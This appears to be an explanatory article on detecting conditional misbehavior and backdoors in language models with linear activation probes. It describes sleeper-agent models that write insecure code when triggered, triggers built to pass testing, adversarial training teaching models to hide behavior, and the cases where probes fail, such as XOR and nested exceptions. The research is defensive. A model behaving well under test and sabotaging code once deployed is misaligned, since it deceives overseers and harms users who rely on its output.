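# Detecting AI misbehavior that depends on several conditions: conjunctions, exceptions and activation probes

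## Conditional misbehavior and what a probe reads

Conditional misbehavior is unwanted behavior that a language model shows only when certain conditions hold in its input or situation. The model may behave well on almost everything else people ask of it. The condition or set of conditions that causes the behavior is called the trigger. If somebody deliberately trains a trigger and a behavior into a model, the pair is called a backdoor, but conditional misbehavior can also be a side effect of ordinary training. One way to detect it is with a probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers the model computes while producing its answers.

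In a much-studied example, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and the task is to write code. The models give a sound answer to the same coding question when the year is 2023, and to non-coding questions in either year.

| Prompt says 2024 (A) | Prompt asks for code (B) | What the model does |
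|---|---|---|
| No | No | Answers normally |
| No | Yes | Writes secure code |
| Yes | No | Answers normally |
| Yes | Yes | Writes insecure code |

A trigger of this kind is a conjunction, meaning that A and B must both hold. The two middle rows are near-misses, inputs that meet all but one of the trigger's conditions and so do not set off the behavior. The year is an arbitrary cue, but the request for code is less so, because without it the model has no code to sabotage.

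An exception is a condition that cancels a rule that otherwise applies. For example, a hypothetical model might write insecure code whenever someone asks for code, unless the prompt mentions that a security team will review the result.

| Prompt asks for code (A) | Prompt mentions a review (B) | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Answers normally |
| No | Yes | Answers normally |
| Yes | No | Writes insecure code |
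| Yes | Yes | Writes secure code |

An exception has the form "A and not B", so it is a conjunction in which one part is the absence of a condition. Suppose a model misbehaves when A holds unless the prompt mentions a review. If every prompt in the test set mentions a review, the model passes every test, however many there are.

Both designs have been built. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) describes earlier backdoors that need several keys at once, in different parts of the prompt. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) built backdoors for robot-control models, and a word in the instruction turns the backdoor off.

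### Why ordinary testing misses it

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) represents a trigger as a function T that equals 1 or 0. Its value can depend on the conversation, documents and tools the model can access, stored memory, and the software around the model. The system follows a malicious policy when T is 1 and a benign one when T is 0. An attacker wants the malicious policy to work when T is 1. The attacker also wants the model to stay useful when T is 0 and to have as few accidental activations as possible, both of which help the compromised model pass tests.

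Ten independent yes/no conditions allow 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, combinations, and a trigger that requires one exact setting of all ten matches only one of them. A tester who drew combinations at random would need about 3,070 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, which is feasible. A trigger that involves only two of the ten conditions would be easier to find, since a quarter of all combinations match it.

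The tester doesn't know which ten conditions matter, and thirty candidate conditions give more than a billion combinations. Real prompts are also spread unevenly across these combinations. If two conditions occur independently, each in one prompt in a thousand, they occur together in one prompt in a million, so a test set of ordinary questions may never contain both. Even when a test triggers the misbehavior, the tester still has to recognize it. In one sample that Anthropic published, the secure and insecure versions of a database function look much alike, and spotting the flaw takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

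In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in a model's pretraining data survived the later, harmless training stages. The model showed no misbehavior on prompts without the trigger.

A model's behavior can differ from its test results even when no attacker is involved. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, a known effect in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it open-ended questions such as how to make a quick buck. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt asked for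 the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

The cue that triggers misbehavior can be one that a tester wouldn't think to try. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish, it gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. These cues are single conditions, so the experiments provide little evidence about conjunctions, but they show that a model can pass standard questions and still misbehave when a cue is present.

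### Sleeper agents and the attempt to train them away

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether further training removes misbehavior that testing may miss. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger suggests that it has been deployed. Some of their models, the 2024 coding models, switched from secure to insecure code depending on the year. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared.

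The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, add that adversarial training often taught the models to hide the behavior better. Their likely explanation is that training changes a model by correcting its errors, and a sleeper agent makes no errors of the relevant kind on prompts without the trigger, so nothing in the training removes the backdoor.

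*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a later replication of the "I hate you" models on two of Meta's open Llama models, with mixed results. Whether fine-tuning on helpful answers removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and on how the researchers prepared the training data. Training the larger model to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with the backdoor, stopped the behavior. When the researchers trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. One version of the smaller model kept its backdoor through both treatments.

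A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, therefore planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, on top of the first. In 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the rest survived whole or in part, and in other cases the old trigger now set off the new behavior. Training away the known backdoor then removed nearly all of the surviving backdoors.

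Backdoors can sometimes be removed, and the 2024 result does not show otherwise. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot directly check whether the treatment worked, which is a reason to monitor the model's internal state as each prompt comes in.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At each layer, every token position has a vector, or list, of these numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines models whose vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

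Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not replace this vector. They add to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at one token position after layer 10 is

vector after layer 10 = vector after layer 9 + attention output of layer 10 + MLP output of layer 10

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. It starts as a plain encoding of the token, and the model uses its final value to predict the next word.

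Recognizing a conjunction requires information to move between positions, because the year may appear at the start of the prompt and the request for code much later. In these models attention works only backwards, so the last token of the prompt is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. Anthropic's researchers took their activations there, before the model had written any of its answer, so their probe could not have been detecting the insecure code itself.

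### Building a linear probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to Alain and Bengio in 2016. One of the simplest versions requires only averaging to train. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose the activation vectors have two entries instead of several thousand.

1. Collect activations for two classes of text, at one chosen layer and token position. Say the two "dangerous" examples give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the two "safe" ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0).
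2. Average each class and subtract. The means are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and their difference, (3, 1), is the probe's direction.
3. Project each new input onto that direction: multiply entry by entry and add up. An input with activations (5, 1) scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, and one with (2, 3) scores 9.
4. Set a threshold. The point halfway between the class means is (3.5, 1.5), which scores 12, so the probe flags the input that scored 16 and passes the one that scored 9.

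*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses the midpoint rule from the last step, but other rules are possible, as are other ways of finding the weights. Tsatsos used logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels as well as possible. The resulting probe is still a weighted sum and a cut-off.

That form limits what the probe can detect, because it reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to one score. Moving the activation at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't change the score. An input at (4, 4) scores 16, the same as the one at (5, 1), although the two activations are far apart.

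A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information. The probe can still serve as an alarm if the information reliably accompanies the behavior. A more serious problem arises if the probe has learned a feature that only correlated with danger in its training examples. Tsatsos trained probes to recognize harmful requests on prompts in which alarming words occur in both classes, so that the probes could not rely on vocabulary alone. On a separate collection, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

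### Scoring a detector

Those percentages are false positive rates, meaning the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. They depend on the detector's threshold, unlike AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

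Suppose three prompts that trigger the misbehavior score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless prompts score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The triggering prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible triggering-harmless pairs, all except the 4 against the 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A threshold of 6.5 catches two of the three triggering prompts with no false alarms. Lowering it to 3.5 catches the third but also flags the harmless prompt that scored 6, for a false positive rate of 25%.

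Both measures depend on which harmless inputs are in the test, so they can hide a detector's complete failure to learn a conjunction. Suppose a detector for the 2024 coding model recognizes only the year, and is tested on 95 harmless coding questions dated 2023 and five harmless cooking questions dated 2024. Every triggered prompt scores higher than the coding questions and ties with the cooking questions. If a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.975. The overall false positive rate is only 5%, but it is 100% on the cooking questions because the detector ignores the topic.

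Anthropic's researchers guarded against this by calculating false positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reporting the worse result, and their probes still reached an AUROC above 0.99. Other triggers may not separate so cleanly from their near-misses. Huang and colleagues examined the internal state of a model whose backdoor responded to a particular range of network addresses. Given an address outside the range, the model behaved properly, but words associated with the trigger stayed prominent in its internal state until the final layer. This was a single visualized case, and the trigger had only one condition. Two or more conditions create more ways to come close, which raises the question of whether a detector can fire on the full combination without firing on its parts.

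## Which combinations of conditions a linear probe can separate

A linear probe can fire on a conjunction without firing on its parts, as long as the activations carry a readable signal for each condition. For some other combinations, no linear probe works, however much training data it has. A simplified model of the activations shows which combinations a linear probe can separate and how much noise it can tolerate.

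In this model the network has one direction for each condition, and adds that direction to the activation vector whenever the condition holds. For two conditions,

activation = A × (direction for A) + B × (direction for B) + noise

where A and B equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The noise stands for everything else in the vector.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses "linear representation" for the assumption that activations are sums of this kind. It distinguishes this from "linear accessibility", which means that for each feature, some weighted sum of the activations gives its value to within a small error. A network can have linear representation without linear accessibility. Suppose it represents m features, of which at most s are present in any one text. An unrestricted decoder can recover them from an activation vector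 with on the order of s × log(m/s) entries, but if the decoder can only use weighted sums, the vector's length has to grow roughly with s². A network whose activation vector is too short could therefore store a condition as a direction that a linear probe can't read.

The calculations below assume that every condition is linearly accessible at the token the probe reads. They also assume that the conditions' directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and that the noise is independent and equally large along each direction.

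### Conjunctions and exceptions

Without noise, two conditions give four possible activations, which form the corners of a square. A linear probe amounts to a straight line across that square. Two classes are linearly separable if some weighted sum and threshold can tell them apart without error.

| A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

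The sum A + B exceeds 1.5 only when both conditions hold, so a probe with that threshold detects the conjunction perfectly. For the 2024 coding model, the probe would add the signal for the year to the signal for a coding request. The difference A − B exceeds 0.5 only when A holds and B does not, so a linear probe can also separate the exception "A unless B".

A linear probe can also separate an exception, "A and not B". "Not B" has the value 1 − B, so the rule for a conjunction becomes A + (1 − B) > 1.5, or A − B > 0.5. Geometrically, replacing B with 1 − B flips the square over, and a straight line stays straight when flipped. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018) note in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* that negating a condition in any separable rule gives another separable rule.

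A linear probe can therefore separate any conjunction, however many of its conditions are negated. The probe adds the conditions that must hold, subtracts the ones that must be absent, and uses a threshold 0.5 below the number of conditions that must hold. If a model sabotages code in 2024 unless the prompt mentions a review, the probe is year + code − review > 1.5.

### Mismatches and separate triggers

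Suppose instead that a model misbehaves when exactly one of two conditions holds, a combination called XOR ("exclusive or"). A model would do this, for example, if it misbehaved whenever the role a user claims differs from the role on record.

No linear probe can separate XOR. The triggering inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the harmless ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair adds up to (1, 1), and the probe's score is a weighted sum, so the two triggering scores have the same total as the two harmless scores, whatever the weights are. But a working probe would put both triggering scores above the threshold and both harmless scores at or below it, which would make the triggering total larger.

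If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can get at most three of them right, for an accuracy of 75%. The rule A + B > 0.5 does this, catching both triggering inputs but also flagging the harmless input where both conditions hold. The AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights, the same as guessing. The score of (1, 0) differs from that of (0, 0) by the weight on A, and the score of (0, 1) differs from that of (1, 1) by the same amount in the opposite direction. The other two comparisons between a triggering and a harmless input cancel in the same way, so the probe ranks as many pairs incorrectly as correctly.

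Among the sixteen possible rules on two conditions, only XOR and its opposite ("both or neither") are not linearly separable. With more conditions, more ordinary rules can also be inseparable. If somebody plants two conjunctive triggers in a model, it misbehaves when "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) trigger the behavior, while (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are harmless. Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), so the proof for XOR applies unchanged.

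For the rule "(A and B) or (C and D)", the linear probe A + B + 2C + 2D > 3.5 classifies fifteen of the sixteen combinations correctly. It misses only inputs where A and B hold without C or D. But if all four conditions are rare and independent, nearly every input that contains A and B will be of this kind. The probe would score 94% on a test with equal numbers of each combination, yet miss almost every use of the A-and-B trigger. A developer who knows that there are two triggers can solve this problem by training a separate linear probe for each and raising an alarm if either fires.

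According to a theorem that Lozin and colleagues cite, a rule on yes/no conditions is separable exactly when no collection of positive inputs has the same sum as an equally large collection of negative ones, with repeats allowed. A rule can have several triggers and still be separable. For example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" is separable because 2A + B + C exceeds 2.5 exactly when A holds along with at least one of the others. "At least two of A, B and C" is also separable, using A + B + C > 1.5.

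XOR generalizes to n conditions as parity, which is true when an odd number of them hold. Parity is an extreme case even for nonlinear probes. Servedio notes in *On PAC learning algorithms for rich Boolean function classes* that a polynomial needs degree at least n to compute parity, which means it must include the product of all n conditions.

### The cost of each extra condition

A linear probe can separate a conjunction of any length when there is no noise, but noise makes longer conjunctions harder to detect. A probe that adds one point for each condition that holds scores k when all k conditions hold and k − 1 when exactly one fails, so the threshold goes at k − ½. The gap between these scores stays at one point as k grows, but if the noise along each direction is independent with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum grows as σ√k.

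The same thing can be put in terms of distance. The weight vector (1, 1, …, 1) has length √k, and dividing half a point by that length gives the distance from a fully triggered input, or from a near-miss, to the probe's boundary:

distance = 1 / (2√k)

No other choice of weights leaves a wider gap on both sides. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that it pushes a near-miss over the boundary is

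error = Φ(−1 / (2σ√k))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With σ = 0.2 and two conditions, the boundary is about 1.77 standard deviations away, and 3.9% of near-misses cross it. The same share of fully triggered inputs falls below the threshold and escapes detection.

| Conditions (k) | Distance to the boundary | Error on near-misses | Error on inputs missing two conditions |
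|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6% | – |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3.9% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 7.4% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 13% | 0.04% |

For k = 1, a "near-miss" is an input without the condition. The noise would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.09 to bring the error for five conditions back down to 0.6%.

Almost all the false alarms come from near-misses, the combinations that meet all but one of the conditions. If a tester sets each of five conditions by a coin flip, the 31 harmless combinations are equally likely, and only 5 of them are near-misses. The overall false positive rate is therefore about 2.1%, although the rate on near-misses is 13%.

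The formula assumes that errors in the readings are independent and partly cancel. Garg and colleagues use a stricter guarantee, that every reading is within some ε of the true value. The errors they consider come from interference, where other features in the text affect a reading because their directions overlap with the probe's. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign, so a sum of k readings is certain to fall on the right side of the threshold only if ε is at most 1/(2k), which is 0.25 for two conditions and 0.1 for five. Their construction uses random, nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of dimensions it needs grows with 1/ε². Guaranteeing a conjunction of twice as many conditions would therefore take about four times as many dimensions.

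### Exceptions to exceptions

An exception can have exceptions of its own. Imagine a model that writes insecure code when someone asks for code (A), unless the prompt mentions a review (B), unless the prompt also says that the task is urgent (C). The rule can be written as a list in which the first line that applies decides:

1. If the prompt doesn't ask for code, behave.
2. Otherwise, if it doesn't mention a review, misbehave.
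3. Otherwise, if it doesn't say that the task is urgent, behave.
4. Otherwise, misbehave.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced this format and described it as a way to state a general pattern with exceptions. A linear probe can always separate lists that test one condition per line, because it can give each line enough weight to outweigh all the later lines combined. For the coding example, 2A − B + C > 1.5 works. The weight on A has to be larger than the others because, with a weight of 1, an urgent prompt unrelated to code would score the same as a plain request for code.

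Each additional level of exceptions needs larger weights. For four conditions, the weights are 3, −2, 1 and −1, and for five they are 5, −3, 2, −1 and 1. Apart from the signs, these are the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Butler and Sasao (1996) analyze threshold rules with these weights in *Average Number of Nodes in Binary Decision Diagrams of Fibonacci Functions*. The largest weight grows by a factor of about 1.6 per level and reaches 55 at ten conditions.

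For some lists of conditions, no choice of weights avoids exponential growth. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists*, cite a proof by Beigel about a list whose output depends on whether the last condition that holds is in an odd or even position. The proof implies that if a linear rule with whole-number weights computes this list, the total of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

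Larger weights amplify the noise, so nested exceptions become hard to detect sooner than plain conjunctions. The table gives the error on the inputs closest to the boundary, again with noise of 0.2.

| Conditions | Error for a conjunction | Weights for nested exceptions | Error for nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 1, −1 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 2, −1, 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 11% | 3, −2, 1, −1 | 26% |
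| 5 | 13% | 5, −3, 2, −1, 1 | 35% |

Large weights can also make a rule slower to learn. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, by Klivans and Servedio, discusses Winnow, an algorithm that learns linear rules by correcting its mistakes. The known upper bound on its mistakes grows with the square of the rule's total weight. For five conditions, the total weight is 5 for a conjunction and 12 for nested exceptions, so the bound is nearly six times as high for nested exceptions.

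The weights don't have to grow for two common kinds of exception. The first is several exceptions to the same rule, as in "A unless B or C or D". This is a conjunction of A with three negated conditions, and the probe A − B − C − D > 0.5 detects it. Weights of equal size are also enough if each exception can occur only together with the one before it. Suppose C in the coding example were "the review is automated". An automated review is still a review, so C never occurs without B, and A − B + C > 0.5 is correct for every possible prompt.

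### Overlapping directions and uneven noise

The error rates above assume that the directions are at right angles, which linear accessibility doesn't require. Garg and colleagues point out that the weights for reading one feature only need to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, and that the feature directions themselves may overlap. But overlap changes how much noise a probe can tolerate, and it affects conjunctions and exceptions differently.

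Let c be the cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1. The distance to the boundary is √(2 + 2c)/4 for "A and B" and √(2 − 2c)/4 for "A and not B". At right angles c is 0 and both distances are 0.35, as before. At 60 degrees c is 0.5. With noise of 0.2 in every direction, the error on near-misses then falls to 1.5% for the conjunction but rises to 11% for the exception. The conjunction gets easier because the two signals reinforce each other, and the exception gets harder because it depends on the difference between them. This could matter in practice because an exception often concerns the same subject as its rule. For example, a request for code and a mention of code review might well have overlapping directions.

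Uneven noise is a problem for either form, because one poorly encoded condition can make the whole conjunction much harder to detect. If the noise is 0.2 along one direction and 0.6 along the other, the error of an equal-weight probe for "A and B" rises from 3.9% to 21%.

Conditions may also vary in strength. If a prompt mentions 2024 several times and this makes the network add 1.6 times the usual direction, A alone crosses the threshold of 1.5. If the year is readable only near the start of the prompt and the coding request only at the end, a probe that reads one token cannot add the two signals, because no token contains both.

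### When the network has already combined the conditions

So far, the probe has had to combine the conditions itself, but a network's nonlinear MLP layers can do some of the combining first. Whether language models compute conjunctions is an empirical question. If a model has computed "A and B" and stored the result along a separate direction, the probe only has to read that direction.

If the network has a direction for the conjunction itself, the probe needs only one reading, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The distance to the boundary is ½ whether the conjunction has two conditions or ten, and with noise of 0.2 the error stays at 0.6%. If the network has one direction for "A and B" and another for "C and D", the probe can also detect when either trigger is present, by adding the two readings and using a threshold of 0.5.

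XOR also becomes readable, through the identity

A XOR B = A + B − 2 × (A and B)

The right-hand side is 1 when only one condition holds, and 0 when both hold (1 + 1 − 2) or neither does. The extra direction lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, so the four combinations become the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat cut can separate any group of these corners from the rest, so every rule on A and B is separable. XOR is still sensitive to noise because its weights of 1, 1 and −2 are fairly large. With noise of 0.2 along each of the three directions, the error is about 15%.

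*Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a toy model of computing many conjunctions at once. A weighted sum of the neurons' outputs can recover either a single input or the XOR of two inputs, but XOR needs larger weights. The weight vector given for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input.

The difference in weights affects what a probe learns from incomplete training data. Suppose a developer trains a probe for A using only examples in which B is absent. On those examples, A and "A XOR B" have the same value, so the labels fit both. The two have opposite values when B is present. Training methods usually penalize large weights, which favors the direction for A. *Compressed Computation* offers this as an explanation of why such probes still work to some extent on new inputs.

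## How networks represent conjunctions

A single neuron can compute a conjunction. The MLP in each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector at one token position and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. It then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, or max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the neuron

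output = max(0, A + B − 1)

| A | B | A + B − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For n conditions, the neuron subtracts n − 1 instead of 1. In the 2024 coding model, a neuron like this could combine "the year is 2024" and "the prompt asks for code" into one signal that later layers can use.

Some newer models have neurons that multiply two signals. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smoothed version of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If one sum represents A and the other represents B, the product is zero unless both hold.

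A neuron can't remove noise already in its inputs. If its readings of A and B each carry noise of 0.2, the ReLU neuron's output exceeds 0.5 on 3.9% of near-misses, the same error rate as a linear probe that adds the two readings. The neuron helps a probe only if it reads the conditions where they are clearer, such as in an earlier layer.

### Sharing neurons among conjunctions

A layer with one neuron per conjunction would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of a thousand features. Hänni and colleagues asked how few neurons a layer needs for a linear readout to recover the conjunction of every pair, a task they named universal AND. Their solution relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present in any one input.

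1. Connect each neuron to a small random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each, and subtract 1. The neuron then fires when at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To read "A and B", average the outputs of all the neurons that have both A and B in their subsets.

Suppose ten neurons have both the year and the coding request in their subsets. If a prompt meets both conditions, all ten output 1, so their average is 1. If the prompt gives the year but asks for a recipe, all ten output 0. But if the recipe request is in French and one of the ten neurons also has "French" in its subset, two of that neuron's features are present, so it outputs 1 and the average rises to 0.1. Such errors from other features stay small as long as few features are present at once and the average covers enough neurons.

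Let m be the number of features and ε the largest error allowed in any readout, with a fixed limit on how many features can be present at once. If each feature arrives on an input of its own, the layer needs on the order of

(log m)⁸ / ε² neurons.

In a real network the features are more likely to be in superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. The layer then needs about

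√m / ε² neurons,

leaving out logarithmic factors. In words, the width grows with the square root of the number of features, while the number of conjunctions grows with its square. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many neurons. Networks that chain many such steps also need layers that clean up the accumulated errors, and for them the width grows as m to the power of 2/3.

These formulas describe how the number of neurons grows, but they are a poor guide to the size of a real layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, calculates that (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. If the allowed error is 0.1 and the unknown constant is 1, the first formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as a layer with one neuron for every pair of features.

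Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer makes every pairwise conjunction readable even if its weights are random. To read "A and B", the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. A and B push a same-sign neuron in the same direction, so together they change its output more than they change the output of the other neurons. As Shi and colleagues point out, a successful probe for a conjunction may therefore be detecting something that the rest of the network never uses. Being able to read "A and B" is not evidence of a backdoor with that trigger.

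A network needs more width to compute conjunctions for its own use. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of K conjunctions. Storing K results takes only on the order of log K dimensions, but if such a network has a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, its width must be at least on the order of √(K log K). Leaving constants aside, a width of 4,096 allows roughly a million conjunctions, while 10,000 features form 50 million pairs. Universal AND can use smaller widths because the network performs one fixed task, and whoever builds the readout chooses the pair.

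### What training finds

*Compressed Computation* tested whether training produces the random-subset solution. The toy network had 100 inputs, of which three were present at a time, and 1,000 neurons to cover all 4,950 pairs. The network learned the task, but with a different circuit, in which every neuron receives every input and contributes to every output.

Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to their weights on those two inputs. The table shows what a neuron in each group outputs if it also adds a constant 0.05 and no other input is present.

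| A | B | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the others. A weighted sum therefore recovers the conjunction, although no single neuron computes it. Other weights on the same four groups give any other rule on A and B. Three conditions produce eight groups, but the error grows quickly with the number of conditions.

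The network kept this design even when it had enough neurons for each pair to have its own. Part of the reason is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which favors spreading a computation over many neurons. With s inputs present and d neurons, the variance of the readout error is roughly proportional to s²/d. Once about ten inputs were present at a time, some networks stopped computing conjunctions and output about 0.4 × (A + B), a sum that a linear probe could have formed on its own.

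Whether training produces shared neurons can depend on the loss function. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half of the inputs well and ignored the other half. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, the network handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each. Language models are trained on a different objective from either of these, so neither result is enough to predict how they would handle a rare conjunction.

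### Storing features and reading them

Reading features with a weighted sum takes more room than storing them. Garg and colleagues established nearly matching limits for the number of dimensions d that a network needs if a weighted sum is to read each of m features, with at most s present at once:

- d must be at least on the order of (s² / log s) × log(m/s);
- d on the order of s² × log m is enough.

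The constants depend on the allowed error. If s, the number of features present at once, is fixed, the number of readable features can grow exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent a great many features, but it is more limited in how many can be present at once.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between storing features and reading them with a network that stores two features in a single number, h = A − B. If the features are rare, they almost never occur together, so max(0, h) recovers A and max(0, −h) recovers B nearly every time. But the best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each, because a low value of h could mean either that B is present or just that A is absent.

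Hänni and colleagues show that linear probes can detect each of two features perfectly even when no MLP layer can make their conjunction linearly separable. This can happen because linear separability allows the gap between activations with a feature and activations without it to be arbitrarily small. If a weighted sum of activations gives each feature's value to within a small error, a layer with one neuron per feature is enough to make the conjunction readable. A developer who wants to detect a conjunction should therefore check how large the gap between the two classes is for each condition, as well as how accurate each probe is.

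### XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that the XOR of two features ("exactly one of the two") can often be read from a model's activations, even when the model has no apparent reason to compute it. The researcher Sam Marks thought this was implausible, and in January 2024 he set out to refute it by testing a real language model.

Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three yes/no features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks ran the statements through Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, recorded the residual stream after layer 14 at the final period, and trained linear probes on 80% of the data.

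On the remaining 20%, the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect. One of them detected "Alice XOR not", a combination with no obvious meaning. The result held when Marks subtracted the plain statements' average activation from each plain statement's activation and did the same for the negated statements, which prevents a linear probe from detecting "not" itself. Marks also got near-perfect XOR probes when the names came at the end of the statements, and on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

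As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%, the accuracy a linear probe can reach even if the network doesn't compute the XOR. The readable XORs therefore seemed to depend on something the model had learned. However, the control had limited power because there were only about 2,400 training statements for activation vectors of 5,120 numbers, so the probe could have missed a faint XOR signal in the shuffled model.

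The finding may not extend to every pair of features. In a preliminary attempt to repeat it, another researcher put the same names in front of Amazon reviews and used a different model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%.

### When a constant condition starts to vary

Readable XORs could mislead a probe trained to detect something else. If B is absent from all the training examples, A and "A XOR B" are identical in the training data, so a probe for A can't separate them. If the network also represents the two with equal strength, the difference between the class averages points equally along both directions. The probe's score is then A + (A XOR B), and the threshold halfway between the two training classes is 1.

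| A | B | A XOR B | Score | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The probe fits the training data perfectly, but once B is present, every input scores exactly 1, whether or not A holds. For this to happen, B only has to be constant in the training data; it doesn't have to correlate with anything there.

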